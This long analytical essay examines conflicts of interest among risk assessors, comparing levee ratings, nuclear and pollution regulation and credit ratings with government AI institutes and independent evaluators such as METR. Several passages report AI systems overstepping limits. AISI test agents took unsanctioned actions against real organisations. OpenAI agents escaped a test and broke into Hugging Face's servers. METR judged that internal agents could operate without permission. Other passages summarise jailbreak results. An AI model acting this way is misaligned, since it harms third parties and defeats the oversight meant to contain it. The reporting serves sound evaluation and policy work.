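The levees west of Tulsa, Oklahoma, had a bad inspection too, and their sponsor used it to get money. The federal government built them during the Second World War, chiefly to protect the oil industry, and about 10,000 people now live behind them. In 2008 the Corps rated them "unacceptable", which made the levee district ineligible for federal help with flood repairs (Insurance Journal, 2013). The Corps also classed them as high-risk, and one of its staff told The Frontier that the Corps wasn't confident they would "perform reliably".

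Todd Kilpatrick, the district's levee commissioner, campaigned for years to have the levees rebuilt, and Oklahoma's politicians joined him. A 2016 law required the Corps to study the system, but the Corps said it had no money to do so. In 2018 Senator James Lankford complained that the Corps itself had identified the levees as among the most likely in the country to fail, according to OK Energy Today's *Decision by Army Corps of Engineers in Tulsa stuns Senator* (2018). That rating, which sponsors elsewhere resented, was Tulsa's best argument for rebuilding.

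In spring 2019 the Arkansas River nearly proved him right. National Guard troops, road crews, the district's staff and the Corps worked around the clock to save the levees. "We were very lucky to have survived this," Kilpatrick told NPR in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2019). One resident had not known about the danger, even though there was a 20-foot sign about evacuating at the end of the street.

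Kilpatrick wanted federal money, so he had a strong reason to stress the danger. But the Corps had reached its own judgment years earlier, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate because it didn't want to pay for the study. The 2019 emergency then supported both of them. A later statement by Cody Rogers, a state senator seeking matching funds, calls for more caution. In the Oklahoma Senate's *Sen. Rogers seeks funding for Arkansas River Levee improvements*, he calls overtopping "very likely" but doesn't say over what period.

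FEMA (2020) confirms that the agency had mapped the levees as accredited since 2012, even though the Corps considered them high-risk. Most homeowners behind them were therefore not legally required to buy flood insurance, while their levee commissioner was telling Congress and the press that the levees might fail.

Tulsa is also the best case against sponsors who want the Corps to withhold its ratings until it has a remedy and a cost. The Corps didn't recommend a repair to Congress until April 2020, when it estimated the cost at $150 million to $200 million, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Tulsa Levee Repairs Get Formal Recommendation for Funding* (2020). If it had kept its ratings private until then, people behind the levees would not have had them during the 2019 flood, and the district would have lacked its main evidence for demanding a study.

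Funding still came slowly. Goodeyon (2022) reported in *USACE to fully fund Tulsa West Tulsa Levees upgrade project* that the Corps had set aside $137.4 million. The state added its share in 2024. By spring 2026, the estimate for the main repairs had reached $191 million, according to the Tulsa Flyer. The Corps expects to start those repairs in 2027, 19 years after it first rated the levees unacceptable.

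## Government AI safety institutes

A national government can gain from the success of AI companies because it taxes them, buys from them and wants them to beat foreign rivals. But a government body that tests AI models has no shareholders, and intelligence agencies can tell it things that developers don't know, such as who is trying to build a biological weapon. Britain and the United States each have such a body. Both have published useful test results, but they rarely say how much risk remains once a model's safeguards are in place.

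### Testing by consent

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department |
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Head | An interim director, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ | No permanent director; the head of NIST is acting director |
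| Models before release | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Yes, by voluntary agreement |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISI, its US counterpart, as tiny and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out making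 it compulsory. While testing stays voluntary, a developer that dislikes an institute's findings can stop sending it models, so CAISI and its British counterpart have a reason to avoid offending developers.

Other officials have more power. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might get the models and that someone might use them for cyberattacks. The public learned this from press reports of a letter, which did little to help people judge how large the risk was.

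### From a test score to a risk

For deliberate misuse, a simple estimate of residual risk is

R = n × s × u × c

Here n is the number of serious attempts each year, s is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, u is the chance that the model's help then turns a failure into a success, and c is the harm. With 20 attempts, a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, a 2% chance that the help is decisive and $10 billion of harm, the risk is $200 million a year. With two attempts it is $20 million, although every test of the model would give the same result.

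The institutes mostly publish evidence about what a model can do, which bears on u, and sometimes publish evidence about s. Developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Testing these models is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't measure the risk that remains when the safeguards are in place.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which carries both institutes' names, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. Without safeguards,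 the American models would therefore be more useful to a criminal. But Moonshot usually lets people download its models, and anyone who does can remove the safeguards, so the scores alone don't show which leaves more risk.

CAISI came closer to judging safeguards in its September 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The gap is large enough to matter, but an 8% failure rate against one common jailbreak doesn't show how the American models would do against a skilled attacker who tried many.

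In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute warned that nobody was defending the simulated network, so it couldn't say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

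The institute tests safeguards too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says it found jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in every system it tested. But its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for an earlier model and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. This comparison is probably the most useful thing either institute has published about safeguards, because it shows how much harder an attacker's job has become. Stating the residual risk would also require an estimate of how many attackers would spend seven hours trying.

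When the British government founded the institute in 2023, it said the evaluations were not meant to designate any system as safe. Lutnick encouraged the opposite expectation of CAISI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a speech in which he said people wanted somewhere to go to ask, "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He added that the government was not going to regulate it. A customer who hears that CAISI has tested a model could easily mistake this for approval, just as house buyers can take FEMA's accreditation of a levee as a promise that it will hold.

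### The institute's own accident

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of the British institute's cybersecurity tests tried and failed to act against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. The institute knew of no harm outside the test.

The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had built into the models. It listed five factors that may have contributed, including its failure to tell the agents what they must not do online, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the activity ended. That was much faster than OpenAI's disclosure of the Medicare breach to the Australian government, and the institute had to admit faults in its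 own test design.

The AI Security Institute then paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that the institute has tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them. The institute resumed most of its work that week. Testing had stopped or slowed for about two months, while developers kept releasing models. The incident also shows that an independent tester can add to the risk it is trying to measure, although a tester that used only weakened models in sealed environments would learn less about real attacks.

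### How a small budget produces reassuring results

A model often does better on a hard task if testers let it run longer, which costs more. The British institute warned in July that cheap tests may understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A government could therefore get more reassuring results by cutting the tester's budget, without asking anyone to change a finding.

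CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. The British institute has much more money and has hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of these recruits may trust their former colleagues too much, or may hope to work for those companies again. But people who have never built advanced AI models would find it much harder to notice what a developer had left out, so the hiring is probably worth the risk.

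### New names and new bosses

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or free speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, so the government was becoming a possible customer of a company whose models it tested. The new name seems to have had a modest practical effect, since the institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended and how people could control ones that don't.

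The American changes went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, he said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in the government, and its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its role as a point of contact is fairly harmless, because any tester needs to talk to developers. But its duty to guard against foreign regulation conflicts with its work as a tester, because a published finding that an American model was dangerous would give foreign governments a good argument for regulating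 it.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a secret process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the process covers. A week later, according to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. The assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came out six weeks after that report, so the pause evidently had exceptions. A government that chooses which evaluations to publish can mislead people with accurate results, as the salesman can in Milgrom's theory.

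CAISI's leadership has been just as unsettled. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of starting, and the replacement resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A presidential order of 29 September had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

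Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Nobody has publicly shown that officials altered a finding, but the center published less, and its overseers were also secretive about the testing rules. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August and still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the administration refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

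A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help someone do the same, which is a good reason for some secrecy but not for withholding the general conclusion. The Corps also withholds its detailed levee assessments, but it still publishes a grade. In a letter published in June, Republican Senator Budd supported the NSA's work and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI has at least kept working in public on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from late November, invites comments on draft guidance for measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do.

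### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already had one agency both promote a dangerous technology and judge its safety. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to license the reactors.

In 1957 the Commission published a study of the worst accident a large reactor might have. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Experts' guesses at the yearly probability for each reactor ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, a 10,000-fold difference. The study was remarkably frank for an agency that promoted nuclear power, but its frightening estimate also helped to show why companies needed a law that Congress was then considering, which would limit the industry's liability and provide public money for victims.

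The Commission was less frank when the results no longer helped it. In 1964 and 1965 its researchers updated the study for bigger reactors, and some of their calculations gave as many as 45,000 deaths. The Commission told Congress in general terms that the consequences could be worse than it had thought, but didn't publish the figures. The figures came out in 1973, after outsiders demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act. By then, researchers working on the Commission's own safety programme had testified to doubts about the emergency systems meant to cool an overheating reactor.

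Congress abolished the Commission, and in January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its licensing and safety work, while a separate new energy agency took over research and development.

The split made it easier to withdraw a reassuring statement. The old Commission had ordered a large study of reactor risk, which the NRC published in 1975 with a summary comparing the danger to that of falling meteorites. In 1978 a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty and that the summary described the study poorly. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Small leaks and operators' mistakes both contributed to the accident, and the full study had identified them as important dangers, though most people would have read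 only the summary.

But the NRC had inherited the old Commission's regulatory staff. President Carter's inquiry into Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional attitude survived, and that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience first. The problem continued after that generation retired. In 2001, NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the delay.

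Politicians can also change an independent regulator's mission and members. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners. Separating CAISI from the Commerce Department would remove one strong reason to understate risk, but the new body would still need its own experts, protection against dismissal for its members, and a duty to publish.

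### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses access.

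A developer therefore can't end an evaluation by withdrawing its cooperation. But the Act protects trade secrets and doesn't require the Office to publish what it finds. The Office is also part of the Commission, which is trying to build up a European AI industry, and the Office's own tasks include promoting AI. This makes its position uncomfortably similar to that of the old Atomic Energy Commission. However, the biggest developers it oversees are American, so Europe has less to lose by criticising them.

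### Who would state the risk under the American bills

By early December 2026 Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, and Anthropic had been circulating a fourth. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the first three, and The Next Web reported on Anthropic's draft in October, after Politico published it.

| Proposal | Who would judge the risk | When the government could stop a model |
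|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers and independent auditors in the July version; the revised bill sets up a regulator and evaluations | If the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, which would have to approve each advanced model | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | If the model is dangerous; it could also require limits on how fast abilities grow |
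| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who would need no licence | Only after showing a court that a catastrophe is imminent |

Approval under the MONITOR Act would show that a regulator had found a model's risk acceptable. Unless the regulator also published its reasons, the public would learn about as much as it does from a levee's 100-year certificate. Requiring approval could also delay useful models, especially if the regulator were short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release. But it argues that, with only about five leading developers, the government might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

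The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would see the most, including models that a company never releases. They might also come to think like the people they work beside, and Moore's experiments suggest that people easily adopt a side's view. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace of progress that Trout and colleagues estimate, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete could grow about 23-fold in that time.

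Anthropic's draft would protect developers from sudden orders like the one the company received in June, and requiring officials to give evidence to a judge is a reasonable safeguard. But the "imminent" test is too strict. A model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over several years would probably not meet it, though few people would accept that risk from a power station. Anthropic called the part that would override some state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it.

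Supporters of the July version of the FRONTIER Act preferred private verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom said that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology but competing verifiers could. Critics of the current administration have another reason to look outside government. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has gutted agencies and is too open to outside interests for people to trust its oversight.

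All three congressional proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. On its *Super Intelligence* web page, the department announced that it had authorised exports to two Gulf companies of computing power equal to up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, to promote "American AI dominance". The department has expertise and contacts that a new agency would take years to build, but a regulator there would answer to a secretary whose job includes selling the industry's products abroad. Congress ended that arrangement for nuclear power in 1975.

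## Hired evaluators and auditors of AI companies

A company can also pay an outsider to evaluate it, as the Corps paid for the civil engineers' review of its Katrina inquiry. Most outside checks work this way. A business chooses its financial auditor, a levee's owner chooses the certifying engineer, and either can choose someone else next time. The best test of this arrangement comes from factories in western India.

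### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The formal safeguards are strict. An audit firm can serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify an auditor who files a false report. But auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking the measurements.

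Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Other plants reported paying 24,000 on average.
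- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. The researchers could then compare the emissions the auditors reported with what the plants were emitting.

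| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really over it | About 34% | About 8% |

The last row assumes that auditors never wrongly reported a plant as over the limit. If some did, the true chances were higher.

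Under the old rules, the false readings clustered just below the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors who invented figures apparently picked ones that wouldn't attract attention. The new rules greatly reduced this clustering but didn't end it.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants assigned to them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

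In the laboratory experiments by Moore and colleagues, however, changing how agents were paid did not significantly change their private valuations. Those agents sincerely believed their biased figures, while many auditors in Gujarat must have known that theirs were false. Better incentives can stop people from lying without changing what they believe. AI evaluators are more likely to believe their biased findings, so Gujarat's remedy might work less well on them.

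About six months after the last audit, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The cuts were mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest audits probably had this effect because the reports went to a regulator that was far more likely to punish large violations harshly. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was more than ten times over.

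The pollution result is weaker than the one on false readings because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on each other. An auditor could keep the extra pay and still file inaccurate reports if no one re-checked the work, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't assigned at random.

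### Ratings paid for by borrowers

A credit rating is another statement of residual risk, since investors use it to judge how likely a borrower is to default. The borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of how this arrangement affects ratings. In one, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The gap between the ratings was wider when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. This widening is better evidence of bias than a constant gap, which might have meant only that the investor-paid agency was too pessimistic.

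Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt that did much damage in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The difference in accuracy between the teams predicted later downgrades. So the agency seems to have had better judgment in-house than its ratings team showed.

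Later reforms mostly didn't change who pays auditors and rating agencies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a non-profit body to oversee financial auditors, with power to investigate and fine them and to decide who may audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. For rating agencies, the act required only a report. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront. This should have reduced the pressure to please issuers, because an agency would earn something even if the issuer disliked its assessment. The Dodd-Frank Act later restricted the other services that agencies can sell to companies they rate.

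A borrower could still choose its rater. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

### METR's report on four companies

AI evaluators often don't take a fee, but they still depend on the companies for access. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has tried to look at the whole industry. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI and combine the results into regular public assessments.

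METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, released in May, which concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly start operating without permission on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation very hard to stop.

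The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but their approval was not required. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required approval, so this was progress, though the companies kept two other powers.

The companies could leave unannounced until they approved the use of their confidential information. The published list of participants shows that the four companies on it stayed, but not whether a fifth started and then withdrew. METR's home page now also names Amazon as a partner in its pilot risk assessments. Amazon may have joined later, but because exits could go unannounced, readers can't tell whether it had started earlier and withdrawn.

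The companies could also redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A careful writer might also drop such a claim, but would apply the same test to flattering ones. The missing comparisons are a bigger loss, because a customer or insurer choosing between developers would want them most.

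METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. On 5 November it published a separate assessment, which covered only Anthropic and addressed a narrower question.

### More access, more redaction

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". METR used high-level access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

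That is a legitimate reason, but it leaves the public with a verdict and little of the evidence for it. METR had the right to reveal that cuts had been made and whether its findings depended on what was cut. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than the undisclosed cuts in the May report.

The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the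 company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out, and Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR do so.

METR disagreed with Anthropic on another point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

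Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to evaluators will create meaningful oversight. These two disagreements are a good sign, but Anthropic chose the evaluator and controls its access, and no law prevents Anthropic from choosing a more lenient evaluator next year.

### How hard an auditor looked

Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to carry one of four "assurance levels", which would show readers how much the auditor could verify.

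| Level | What it means | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Proposed as the baseline for advanced AI |
| 2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
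| 4 | The auditor can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale would stop a quick review from passing as a thorough one. But it measures confidence in the audit, and auditors could do a very thorough audit and find that the company is very dangerous. Customers could easily mistake "level 2" for a safety grade, so an audit report should put the estimated risk next to the level.

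Brundage and colleagues also propose rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving from an AI company to an auditor, or the reverse. The paper calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that Sarbanes-Oxley created. Some of its many authors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR and Transluce, but the rules would apply to those organisations too.

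A cap on the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one client would also help. Suppose a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the client. An auditor that gets 40% of its income from that client expects to lose 12% of its income by being frank. With a 10% cap, it would expect to lose at most 3%. But there are only about five leading developers, so under that cap they could provide at most half of an auditor's income. Donors, governments or smaller clients would have to supply the rest.

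A cap wouldn't protect an evaluator's access, though. METR's admission suggests that fear of losing access can affect an evaluator's choices even when the companies aren't its paying clients.

### The AEF-1 standard and what it misses

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has a standard for independence called AEF-1. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances. It also requires evaluators to publish a policy on conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts relevant to an evaluation.

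Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives several examples:

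| Evaluation | Tie | Does a specific AEF-1 question cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job | No |
| METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | One contributor had recently left OpenAI | No |
| Transluce's study of mental-health behaviour, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o | One author had earlier consulted for OpenAI | No |
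| Goodfire's planned work inside OpenAI | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 | Yes, if Anthropic still owns the stake; Goodfire would have to disclose it |

Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist. A job offer gives an evaluator a more direct reason to be lenient than most of the interests the AEF-1 checklist covers. But the standard also includes a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator could read as covering all four cases. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's account of its process, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. None of his examples shows that a tie changed a finding.

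The Goodfire case differs from the others because the tie is to a rival. An evaluator partly owned by Anthropic would have a reason to be too hard on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points to a rule of two American heart associations that lets a panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let someone with ties to a rival run tests but not write the conclusions.

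### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the non-profit evaluator's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. It would accept such work but promises to disclose it, and it refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control.

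Donations from individual employees are safer than a fee from their company, since nobody at Anthropic can cancel them as a group. But employees who give to AI safety probably own shares in their employer, and they may stop giving to an organisation they think has treated the company unfairly. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. An evaluator that gets almost a third of its money from Anthropic's staff is a borderline case under that rule.

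METR also relies on donors. According to its home page, AI companies have also given it access to models and free *tokens*, the units in which developers measure and charge for use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It is sensible for an evaluator to accept free use of a model, because it would otherwise have to spend donations on the products it is testing. But free use gives the companies some influence, and evaluators should publish its value.

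Bak-Coleman complains more broadly that the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two. He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose donors' stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could easily list its largest donors and ask each whether it owns a substantial share of any AI developer.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

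An evaluator inside a company gets much of its information from the staff, who need to feel safe talking to it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October, a week before the company's public statement. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

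OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

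Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may be unable to describe a leak without making it worse. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. But OpenAI's account is too vague to check, and the company could have let an outside lawyer examine the evidence and publish a short conclusion.

Even if OpenAI was right, its other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less. The company should give staff written rules on what they can tell an approved evaluator and promise not to punish anyone who follows them. Without such rules, employees will tend to keep quiet when they are unsure. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in November, with Goodfire among the assessors.

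### Testing from the outside

Evaluators can make some measurements without the developer's permission. Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public tracker of its safety tests on 1 December 2026. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run them on new models and publish every result. They keep the test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. By early December the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

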